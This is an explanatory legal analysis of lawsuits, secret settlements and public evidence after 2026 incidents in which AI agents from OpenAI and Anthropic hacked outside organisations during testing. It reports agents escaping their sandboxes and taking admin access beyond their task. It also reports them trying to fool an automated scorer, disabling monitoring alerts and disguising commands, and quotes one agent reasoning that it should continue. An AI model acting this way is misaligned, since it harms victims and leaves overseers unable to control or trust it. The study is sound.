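The leading case on this kind of loss is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors in its network who referred patients to providers outside it. The association, which represents doctors, sued under the UCL. Its staff had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and helping doctors respond. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that staff time could count as lost money or property, and that the association did not have to show it had paid anyone extra.

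However, the court set limits. The organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute began, the practice must threaten that mission, and the organisation must have spent the time or money in response to the threat. Time spent preparing or pursuing the lawsuit does not count.

Dozens of hours are enough if they meet these conditions. An escaped hacking agent plainly threatens the mission that LASST's name describes. But OpenAI could argue that briefing regulators about unsafe technology is LASST's ordinary work, so the attack did not divert it from other work. The medical association was also helping members whom Aetna's policy directly affected, whereas LASST was mostly telling other people about an attack on a company it does not represent.

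Federal courts are less sympathetic to this kind of claim. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation could not "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant's action. That decision does not bind California's courts. If OpenAI moved LASST's case to federal court, a judge who found no standing would normally send it back to state court, so the move would not help OpenAI much.

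The rule against counting preparation for a lawsuit is probably more dangerous for LASST. LASST sued ten weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and litigation is a large part of what it does. The same research could easily have gone into both the briefings and the complaint. LASST will need time records that separate work on the briefings from work on the lawsuit, and OpenAI can use discovery to look for emails in which LASST's staff planned the lawsuit before the briefings.

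LASST should survive a motion to dismiss, but it could still lose on standing later. Even in the Aetna case, the Supreme Court decided only that the association had enough evidence to go to trial on that issue.

If LASST loses on standing, the court may never decide whether OpenAI violated CDAFA. Hugging Face would be no worse off, but would have learned little. A loss on the meaning of CDAFA could hurt Hugging Face more if LASST appealed. For example, a published appellate decision that "knowingly" requires actual knowledge would bind the trial judge in a later suit by Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face had no say in how LASST argued the case.

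Whitmer is also one of the lawyers in a much broader suit that four other non-profits, including Public Citizen, filed in the same court on 12 November. They are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under the UCL and seek only an injunction. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack alongside an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, access to an Australian health database and the false tip to Philadelphia's police.

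These plaintiffs use the intrusions mainly as evidence of a greater danger. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, and they rely heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. No defendant had responded in court by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The four groups face the same test of standing as LASST but are asking for far more. A judge who would order safer hacking tests might well refuse to stop a whole industry's research.

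### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI organisations in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the UCL by misleading users and the public about its testing. He wants an injunction, an order to stop the harm, disgorgement (giving up profits from the unlawful conduct) and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The UCL expressly lets the attorney general sue, so Bonta does not have to show that the state lost anything.

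OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Bonta alleges that agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including one that stores the company's passwords and keys. The agents also entered outside organisations' systems and sometimes reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees have a stronger privacy complaint than people whose public posts an agent merely read, but may not know they have one.

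Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. He blames a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

The figure of 80 is weaker evidence of foreseeability than it appears. OpenAI could have taken warning only from incidents it knew about before the July attack, and it discovered many of its agents' actions much later. The state would do better to focus on the takeover of OpenAI's internal server, because staff already knew about it when they restarted the tests.

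Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's report in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This point bears more on the risk of another attack, because OpenAI's later improvements to its monitoring are less reassuring if agents can switch it off.

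Bonta says OpenAI has not disclosed "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says it sent back public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, with only general descriptions of selected incidents.

Even if OpenAI's response to the subpoena was incomplete, it was not necessarily unlawful, because a company may object that a demand is too broad or covers privileged material. OpenAI also gave the state the figure of more than 80, which suggests at least some cooperation. But the state cannot learn from a total which systems the agents entered or what they took, details Bonta can now seek through discovery.

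Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it, including technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a system for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He promised to keep cooperating with Bonta's office. Being singled out is a weak legal defense, because other companies' violations would not excuse OpenAI's. The published reports are a better response to the charge of secrecy, but they mostly concern Hugging Face and cover the other incidents in much less detail.

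Governments have used California's public nuisance law against manufacturers. The law covers substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million.

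Lead paint was in a great many houses, whereas the known intrusions mostly affected separate organisations and injured nobody. Bonta argues that a future escape could endanger anything that depends on a computer or the internet. A judge might accept that such a serious risk is itself a nuisance, but that would extend the lead paint decision considerably.

The deception claim is more conventional. The state would have to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. It would not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statements. A judge could compare what OpenAI said about its safeguards with what its staff were reporting internally. General promises to take safety seriously would be hard to prove false, so the outcome would depend on how specific the statements were.

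The possible penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. At $2,500 per violation, OpenAI's maximum penalty would be $200,000 if a court counted 80 losses of control, and $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered. The maximum could be higher if the court counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

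### Other government action

Other states acted on the Hugging Face attack before California sued. In August, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency and accountability, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI did not have to answer the letter, but on 24 August Alabama, one of the 15, announced a subpoena, which a court can enforce. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) is investigating what he calls a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards.

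In the largest group of state lawsuits, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages suicide and violence. The states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits do not concern intrusions. A ruling in one of them might clarify whether a chatbot is a product, but it would not decide who is responsible for a break-in.

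Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Unlike LASST, Florida also seeks damages on behalf of its residents, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*.

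On 28 September Florida asked the court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Such an order could prevent intrusions. But Florida originally sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI could object that a ban on developing new models goes well beyond that.

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. CBS News reported in October that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents as well as privacy policies. The agency deals mainly with unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so a hacked business might not be its first concern.

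In Europe, the intrusions are the main issue. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models, but The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the companies' tests.

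### What would a victim gain?

Suppose LASST or California wins. A hacked company would get much less from either victory than from winning its own case.

| | LASST wins | California wins | The hacked company wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair costs | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Court order for safer testing | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Civil penalties | No | Yes, but for public funds | No |
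| OpenAI's records | Only what becomes public | Only what becomes public | Through its own discovery |

The UCL does not provide for damages, even when the state sues. A court can order restitution, which means returning money or property the defendant obtained through the unlawful practice. OpenAI did not receive the money Hugging Face paid its forensic specialists, so restitution would not cover that bill. The Modal customer whose program the agents took over has a somewhat better argument, because OpenAI got the use of computing power the customer was renting.

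Disgorgement, the recovery of a company's unlawful profits, would not help Hugging Face much either. California's attorney general has been able to obtain it under the UCL since 2024, but the money goes into a fund for victims of consumer fraud, and a hacked company would hardly count as one. It would also be hard to calculate what OpenAI earned from a careless test of a model it never sold.

Victims could gain more from the evidence. If California forces OpenAI to list every incident, some organisations may learn that an agent entered their systems. Hugging Face would have no automatic right to the documents OpenAI gives the state, but it could use any evidence made public at trial.

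Hugging Face might also be able to use the court's findings in the state's case. Since *Bernhard v. Bank of America* (1942), California has generally barred a party that fully argued an issue and lost from contesting it again with a different opponent. If a ruling for the state depended on finding that the July attack was foreseeable, OpenAI might be unable to deny that in Hugging Face's negligence case. Hugging Face would still have to prove its losses and overcome the economic loss rule.

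Waiting for such a finding is risky because neither suit pauses the time limits for the victims' own claims. Hugging Face's earliest deadline falls about 20 months after California filed its complaint, and a contested case of this size, with appeals, could easily take longer.

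## How do settlements keep incidents out of public view?

A developer can pay a hacked company in return for a promise not to sue and not to talk about what happened. If they agree before anyone files a lawsuit, the dispute leaves no court record. They usually don't need a judge's permission, although some laws limit what they can hide.

### Has anyone settled over an AI intrusion?

No settlement or payment over an intrusion by OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents appears to have become public by early December 2026. OpenAI has probably not met Hugging Face's $100 million demand, because Hugging Face would have good reason to announce computing power meant for its users. But OpenAI could have paid Hugging Face's repair bills without either company announcing it.

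The lack of reports of settlements with the other victims is little evidence that there were none. Anthropic declined to identify the companies Claude had broken into, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so reporters cannot ask them whether they have received any money. In July Anthropic wrote that it was "working with them to remediate", which could mean technical help, payment or both. OpenAI also did not name the four services where its agents had entered accounts. The public knows that Modal was one of them because a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose report CTech carried.

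A victim may also keep quiet without a settlement. Anthropic left the affected organisations out of its October disclosure partly because they asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so a settlement can no longer hide the attack. It could conceal only the amount paid and any evidence that OpenAI handed over.

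### How does a dispute disappear?

A settlement usually starts with a private demand letter. The two sides can then negotiate fairly freely, because California does not let a claimant use a settlement offer to prove the other side was liable. If they hire a mediator, state law also keeps almost everything they say in the mediation out of court.

To settle, the victim and the developer sign a contract. The victim gives up its right to sue, in a clause called a release, and the developer pays but normally admits nothing. A confidentiality clause may cover only the amount, or it may also cover the existence of the settlement and the facts of the break-in. If the victim discloses anything the clause covers, the developer can sue it for breach of contract.

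A hacked company that signs a release could give up claims for harm it does not yet know about. Under section 1542 of California's Civil Code, a general release does not cover claims that the signer did not know about and that would have affected its decision, but companies routinely waive this protection. In September, for example, Anthropic disclosed that one company had suffered further harm, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July. If that company had signed a broad release in August without knowing this, it might have lost its claim for the further harm. The company could still try to cancel the contract if Anthropic had deliberately misled it.

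If the two sides can't agree on an amount, they can ask an arbitrator to decide. The hearing is private, and the decision is binding but sets no precedent. A victim that isn't already bound by the developer's terms of use would have to agree to arbitration after the break-in. If the winner needs a court to enforce the decision, it can become public, but a developer can avoid this by paying promptly.

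Secrecy is harder to arrange once a victim sues, because the complaint is normally public. The parties can still ask the judge to keep discovery documents confidential or to seal a settlement. *Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) describes a case in which two families blamed their illnesses, including a teenage girl's rare cancer, on chemicals from a Xerox plant in New York State. Xerox paid them about $4.75 million in 1988 without admitting liability. The judge sealed all the court records and banned the families and their lawyers from discussing the case publicly.

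Parties can often keep a settlement private without asking the court to seal it, because they can keep the contract to themselves and tell the court only that the case is over. Hugging Face has done this. FriendliAI, a Korean start-up, sued it for patent infringement, and in January 2025 the two companies told a federal court in Delaware that they had reached a "confidential agreement". According to *Hugging Face settles suit with AI startup FriendliAI* (2025), FriendliAI dropped the case "with prejudice", so it cannot sue again over the same claim. The court record therefore shows what FriendliAI alleged, but not whether it was right or whether anyone paid.

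Another victim could later try to get the settlement contract through discovery. A confidentiality clause does not override a court order, but the victim must show that the contract is relevant to its own case. OpenAI recently failed to show this when it asked for the terms of Apple's settlement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had sued over the use of ChatGPT in Apple's devices. A federal court in Texas found the settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. A later victim of an AI intrusion would have a better chance of getting the developer's records of the tests than of learning what the first victim received.

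### What is silence worth?

Suppose a hacked company has a $2 million claim and a 40% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $0.5 million. On average the company would win $0.8 million and spend $0.5 million, so it should accept any offer above $0.3 million. The developer would expect to lose $0.8 million and spend $0.5 million, so it should pay up to $1.3 million. They should settle for an amount between those two figures.

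The developer will pay more if a trial would alert other victims. Daughety and Reinganum model a defendant that knows whether it has harmed someone else, while that other victim doesn't yet realise who was responsible. A trial always alerts the other victim. An open settlement is less likely to do so, and a confidential one less likely still. In their model, the most a defendant will pay to settle is

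pd + k + (1 − g)V

Here p is the chance of losing at trial, d the damages and k the defendant's trial costs. V is the expected cost of the later claims, and g is the chance that the later victims find out despite the settlement.

Suppose that later claims would cost the developer $5 million if everyone found out.

| First case ends in | Chance that later victims find out | Later claims avoided | Most the developer would pay |
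|---|---|---|---|
| An open settlement | 80% | $1.0 million | $2.3 million |
| A confidential settlement | 50% | $2.5 million | $3.8 million |

Secrecy can add as much as $1.5 million to the settlement price. If the two sides settle at the midpoint between $0.3 million and $3.8 million, the victim receives $2.05 million, slightly more than its whole claim, even though it would probably have lost at trial.

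Part of the money paid for silence comes at the expense of victims who never learn they have a claim. Daughety and Reinganum write that the later plaintiff in effect "provides some (or all) of the hush money".

In this first model, the defendant's fault towards one victim is no evidence of its fault towards another. Secrecy always helps the first victim and hurts the later one, but victims may gain on average, and the economists draw no firm conclusion about whether the law should allow secrecy. Their model also leaves out continuing danger, such as a developer repeating an unsafe test.

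*Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2002) looks at cases where the same fault harms several people and later victims learn about the strength of their own claims from how the first case ended. In these cases, the later victim loses more from secrecy than the first one gains, so victims are worse off on average. Total spending on trials falls, but the defendant expects to pay less for the harm it causes and so has less reason to take care.

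The AI intrusions look more like this second model. Anthropic says all four of its known incidents involved the same testing partner and the same kind of open connection. If one victim proved in court that Anthropic should have checked the connections, the others could use much of the same evidence.

A case in the 2002 paper shows how much a company may value keeping a settlement secret. In the 1990s, 178 residents of two trailer parks in North Carolina sued the oil company Conoco over petrol that had leaked into their drinking water. Conoco settled during the trial, and the judge sealed the agreement. A court clerk then mistakenly gave a copy to a reporter, whose newspaper printed the main details on its front page. The judge punished the reporter and the newspaper for contempt. Conoco was facing more than fifty similar claims at the time, and the judge based the civil penalty on how much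 more those claims were now likely to cost it. An appeals court later reversed the contempt findings because the judge had not followed the right procedure.

The $2.5 million saving in the example above is probably too high for most AI intrusions so far. Most victims' losses are too small to justify a suit, so later claims against a developer would total several million dollars only if there were many victims, or a few with large losses.

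In both models, later victims don't know who harmed them. That fits the situation when a developer has just found a break-in in its own logs. But by September Anthropic had notified everyone it knew to be affected. After that, a secret settlement could hide from them only how much another victim had received and what evidence that victim had seen. Hiding this is still worth something to a developer, but much less than hiding the break-in.

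A developer may also want to avoid bad publicity, though secrecy is not always the best way to do that. In August, a Fortune (2026) headline described a PR crisis that was costing OpenAI millions, but the article also reported that many people were praising the company's openness. A developer caught paying a victim to stay silent would probably get much less sympathy.

### What have other AI settlements made public?

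The Character.AI cases show how little the public may learn even after a lawsuit. In January 2026, Megan Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. None of the court documents gave the terms, although judges still had to approve the agreements, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026).

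Because these families had sued before settling, their allegations are public, and so is Judge Conway's early ruling that the app could count as a product. If Garcia had settled after a demand letter, without suing, other plaintiffs could not cite that ruling.

Later the same month, Snap settled a suit over addiction to its app for an undisclosed sum, and TikTok followed on undisclosed terms just before the trial, according to the Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). Meta and YouTube went to trial and lost in March. Because Snap and TikTok settled, the public has no jury verdict on either company in that case and doesn't know what they paid.

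Anthropic's settlement with authors was very different because the two sides had to disclose the amount. The authors had sued over millions of pirated books that Anthropic had used to train Claude, and a judge had let them proceed as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In August 2025, the two sides told the court that they had agreed to settle and asked it to pause discovery. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s settlement with authors may be the ‘first domino to fall’*, noted that they had not yet disclosed the amount. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and the judge gave preliminary approval in September after asking for more detail about how authors would claim.

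Anthropic could not have kept this settlement secret. In a federal class action, the judge must decide whether the settlement is fair, and the lawyers must tell class members what they are being offered. But the agreement ended the case before a trial could show how Anthropic's staff made their decisions.

Settlements with the government are usually public too. The US Justice Department announced that OpenAI would pay $3.2 million to settle claims that it had favoured workers with temporary visas over American ones, according to Law360's *OpenAI To Pay $3.2M In DOJ Visa Worker Bias Settlement*.

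The AI intrusions known so far are more likely to end like the Character.AI cases, or without any filing. Most hit only a few companies, whose losses differed, so a class action by those companies is unlikely. Customers could form a class if an agent copied the same kind of data from thousands of them, and the amount of any settlement would then probably become public.

### How common are secret settlements?

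Nobody has good overall figures on secret settlements. Daughety and Reinganum explain that courts record a case that ends in a private confidentiality agreement as a voluntary dismissal, so the record does not show whether there was a settlement or whether it was secret. Disputes that end before a lawsuit do not appear in court records.

In 2004 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, published a study of almost 289,000 civil cases in 52 federal districts. It found sealed settlement agreements in 1,270 of them, or about 0.44%. The complaint was still public in 97% of the cases with sealed agreements.

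In a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, William Sage and colleagues read 124 medical malpractice settlements made by the University of Texas's health system and found that 110 (89%) included a confidentiality clause. All 110 clauses prohibited disclosing the settlement's terms and amount. More than half also forbade the patient to reveal that there had been a settlement, and 46% forbade disclosing the facts of the claim. About a quarter prohibited reports to regulators.

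Judges therefore seal few settlements, but private confidentiality clauses can be routine. One health system's contracts don't show what AI developers would do, though a developer facing several possible claimants has a similar reason to ask for confidentiality. The Texas figures show why the wording of these clauses matters. If a clause hides only the amount, the victim can still warn others about how the agent got in.

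### What can a settlement not hide?

A release binds only the parties that sign it. If OpenAI settled with Hugging Face, the suits by LASST and California would continue, and California could still demand documents from both companies. A settlement would not stop questions from Congress either. Members of a Senate subcommittee have written to OpenAI's chief executive to ask about the break-in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

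A company cannot use a contract to escape a legal duty to report a data breach. California requires a business to tell residents within 30 days if an intruder has taken certain unencrypted personal data, such as a name with a Social Security number or an email address with its password. If the breach affects more than 500 residents, the business must also send a copy of the notice to the attorney general, who publishes it.

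Data breach notification rules may not make an AI intrusion public. The duty to notify falls mainly on the hacked company, which may not know about the break-in until the developer tells it. The notice must explain what happened but need not name the intruder, so customers may never learn that an AI agent was involved. Neither stolen code nor an email address alone counts as personal data, so most of what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents are known to have taken might not require a notice.

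The EU's GDPR goes further, because its definition of personal data includes an email address that identifies someone. A company must report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell those people if the risk is high. Britain has essentially the same rules. Regulators do not have to publish these reports, so the public may still not hear of a break-in.

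Listed American companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A few hundred thousand dollars in repairs would rarely be material to a large company. Some newer laws also require AI developers to report serious incidents.

A confidentiality clause cannot lawfully stop someone from reporting a crime. In California, taking money to conceal a crime is an offence, so a developer's lawyers would be foolish to ask a victim to do it. They could still ask the victim not to talk to journalists or other companies, and that might be enough to keep the incident out of public view.

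Whistleblower laws protect some people who know about an incident. The Securities and Exchange Commission bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting possible securities law violations to the agency. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Neither rule clearly covers an engineer who wants to tell the public about an ordinary break-in at another company.

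Florida has one of the strongest laws against secret settlements. Under its Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990, a judge may not issue an order that conceals a "public hazard", and a contract that conceals one is unenforceable. The Act defines a public hazard as something, such as a product or procedure, that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". News organisations can challenge such an order or contract in court.

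A hacking test that has already let agents escape arguably fits that description, if the developer keeps running it the same way. But a court might decide that "injury" means physical harm, which none of the known intrusions caused. The Act may also not apply to a contract between two Californian companies. California restricts secret settlements mainly in cases of sexual misconduct, harassment and discrimination, and has no general rule like Florida's for dangerous products.

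Daughety and Reinganum (2002) suggest instead that a judge could require the parties to state under oath, before the settlement is sealed, that the defendant had not harmed anyone else in a similar way. If the parties had settled by private contract and other victims turned up later, a court could refuse to enforce the promise of silence. OpenAI could hardly have made such a statement in September, when it was notifying dozens of third parties. The proposal is weak for private contracts, because a court would see one only if someone broke it and the developer sued.

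### When is secrecy justified?

For a hacked company, the strongest argument for settling confidentially is speed. It might get $200,000 within weeks by agreeing to stay silent, while a lawsuit could take years and cost more than the company recovered. A developer may also be more willing to show a victim the agent's records if it knows they will stay confidential. Victims need that access because the developer holds most of the evidence, as Lowenstein Sandler pointed out after Anthropic's July disclosure.

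A victim may also want to stay unnamed to protect both its security and its reputation. A detailed account of how an agent got in would help other hackers until the victim had fixed the weakness. In July, Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts, saying it did so to protect the affected organisations.

Lawyers have long disagreed about how much harm secret settlements do. David Luban cited allegations that such settlements had hidden defects in products including breast implants, heart valves and pickup trucks. Arthur Miller argued that in many cases the secrecy had caused no further harm, often because the information was available elsewhere. Miller's argument is weaker for AI intrusions, since the developer may be the only one that knows an agent was responsible.

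Protecting a victim justifies hiding its name and any weakness it has not yet fixed, but not the developer's own mistakes. A developer can disclose an incident without identifying the victim, as Anthropic did when it described its incidents publicly. Anthropic also agreed to let the research group METR see its transcripts and interview employees, who may share confidential information with METR.

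A settlement could work in the same way. The victim would stay anonymous, while the developer published the dates, the cause of the escape and the kind of data the agent had taken. But a victim that insisted on publication might receive less money, because the developer might pay extra for confidentiality. In the example with the $2 million claim, an even split would give the victim $2.05 million for a confidential settlement and $1.3 million for an open one, and few companies would accept $750,000 less in order to warn others.

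## What does the lack of court cases do to the evidence on AI harms?

Because no hacked company has sued, most of what the public knows about the intrusions of 2026 comes from people who chose to publish it, mainly the developers. No victim's lawyer has questioned the developers' staff under oath or read their internal messages. The small number of cases is also weak evidence that AI agents do little harm, since most intrusions would never reach a court. More lawsuits might not produce better evidence, because companies that fear being sued tend to write less down.

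### What can a lawsuit bring out?

In March 2010 Brooke Melton died in a crash in her Chevrolet Cobalt, and her parents sued General Motors. An engineer working for the family compared ignition switches from several Cobalts and found that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. The old switch could slip while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. In April 2013 the family's lawyer questioned the GM engineer responsible for the switch, who denied under oath that he knew of any change. Documents later showed that he had approved the change in 2006.

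GM settled with the family that September and began recalling cars in February 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The federal road safety agency had considered an investigation in 2007 but decided against it.

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, explains in *When All Else Fails* (2007) why private lawyers sometimes find what regulators miss. A manufacturer usually knows more than anyone else about the dangers of its product and has little reason to share what it knows. Regulators have small budgets and depend heavily on what companies tell them, whereas a lawyer who will get a share of the award has good reason to keep investigating. That incentive is much weaker for AI intrusions, because most victims' losses are too small to cover the cost of an investigation.

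Lawsuits can also produce new evidence. Residents near a DuPont plant in West Virginia sued over a chemical, PFOA, in their drinking water. Under a 2004 settlement, DuPont paid for independent scientists to study PFOA's effects. They used data from about 69,000 people and found probable links with six diseases, including kidney cancer.

Even defendants may learn from lawsuits. In *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012), Joanna Schwartz, another law professor, studied police departments that reviewed the suits against them. She found that departments had learned from suits about misconduct missing from both civilian complaints and officers' own reports. The case files were also often fuller than those of internal investigations. But few departments reviewed their suits.

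A court could help resolve at least two disagreements about the Hugging Face attack. One is about the agents' goal. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, the outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents could already generate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. If the researchers are right, keeping the solutions off Hugging Face would not have prevented the attack. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and nobody has had to reconcile the two accounts. At a trial, experts for each side would have to defend their explanation under questioning.

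The other disagreement is over whether OpenAI's lawyers discouraged its internal investigators from looking into other incidents. Reuters reported that they did, and OpenAI denies it, according to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). Reuters relied on unnamed sources. In a lawsuit, the investigators could have to testify, although OpenAI might be able to keep its lawyers' advice secret.

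Hugging Face asked for the full execution traces, and so did John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later left. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July he called for a detailed transcript of the attack and asked whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. The law firm Steptoe points out that the agents' written notes could have legal consequences. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its assignment but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." With the complete record, an expert could work out when a person reading such notes would first have seen the danger.

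Evidence from discovery often stays confidential, especially if the case settles. Minnesota's suit against the tobacco industry was an exception. The companies had to hand over about 35 million pages, and the 1998 settlement required them to make the documents public.

### Who chose what the public knows about the intrusions?

OpenAI did not have to publish as much detail about the Hugging Face attack as it did, as the newsletter Platformer points out. Its technical report includes facts that damage the company, such as the warnings of May and June. But OpenAI chose what to include. It left out the prompt it had given the agents, all computer code, and the agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Its account of the 27 June alert has one sentence on the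 decision to let the test continue and gives no reasons for it, although a jury in a negligence case would want those reasons more than almost anything the report contains.

OpenAI also chose how to present the attack. Klonick argues that its first announcement in July attributed the escape to the models' extraordinary ability rather than to poor containment, so "the apology doubles as an advertisement".

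For other incidents, OpenAI set up a disclosure framework in September, conceding that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep cases to itself. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent got around the access controls of a government website, which OpenAI did not name, and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data (Forlini, 2026).

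Outsiders have sometimes reported incidents before the developer did. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. Outside researchers then found signs of the agents on a dozen more websites, including one where they had exposed a user's access key. Fortune (2026) described these findings two days later. OpenAI's list was therefore incomplete in early September, and nobody outside the company can tell how complete it is now.

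Anthropic likewise decided what to search for and what to publish. PBS reports that the company's July review looked for signs that models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. The review was not designed to find harm by agents that were allowed online. It also missed the January intrusion, and only Anthropic had the records to search again. The public still lacks the victims' names, most of the transcripts and any account from the victims.

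Hugging Face's timeline is the best check on OpenAI's account because it rests largely on the victim's own records. According to the passages that Schneier quotes, the company matched the agents' logs, from a computer they had used as a base, against its own platform's logs. It then used a freely downloadable AI model to decipher most of the commands the agents had disguised. The timeline covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and it could not show what OpenAI's staff knew. Hugging Face also chose what to publish, with some help from OpenAI, and has its own reputation for security to protect.

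METR and Redwood's investigation was only partly independent. Besides limiting the dates, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a description of the terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the researchers' private version had more than a hundred. Under the agreed terms, the researchers did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

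The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and warn that it may have judged the agents too charitably. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also say they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

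The investigation still provides the best evidence on how the agents behaved. OpenAI gave the researchers transcripts that it said were unredacted, and invited them back twice when their data had gaps. But a victim has to prove what people at OpenAI did wrong, which was not the subject of the investigation.

Evaluators also provide some evidence. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute and a second testing organisation both reported models hacking during tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). However, an evaluator can describe only its own tests and chooses what to publish about them.

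The press has reported much larger numbers, but outsiders cannot check them. Unnamed sources told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These included failed attempts and tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. In August, Reuters had been unable to establish how many incidents OpenAI's investigators had found or when they had happened, according to its story carried by Insurance Journal (2026). The figure of tens of thousands suggests that the companies hold far more material than they have published, but it cannot be used as an estimate of the number of break-ins.

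### Why are few cases weak evidence of little harm?

Most intrusions never get close to a court ruling. The numbers below are invented, but each step is an obstacle that real victims face.

| Stage | Intrusions left | Why the others drop out |
|---|---|---|
| All intrusions | 100 | |
| Somebody detects the intrusion | 40 | Nobody checks the logs |
| The victim traces it to a developer | 20 | The developer has not come forward, or a criminal used an open-weight model |
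| The victim makes a claim | 2 | The loss is too small, or the victim wants to stay unnamed |
| A court rules | 0.6 | The two sides settle, or the victim gives up |

In this example, each intrusion has a 0.6% chance of leading to a ruling, so one ruling would stand for about 167 intrusions.

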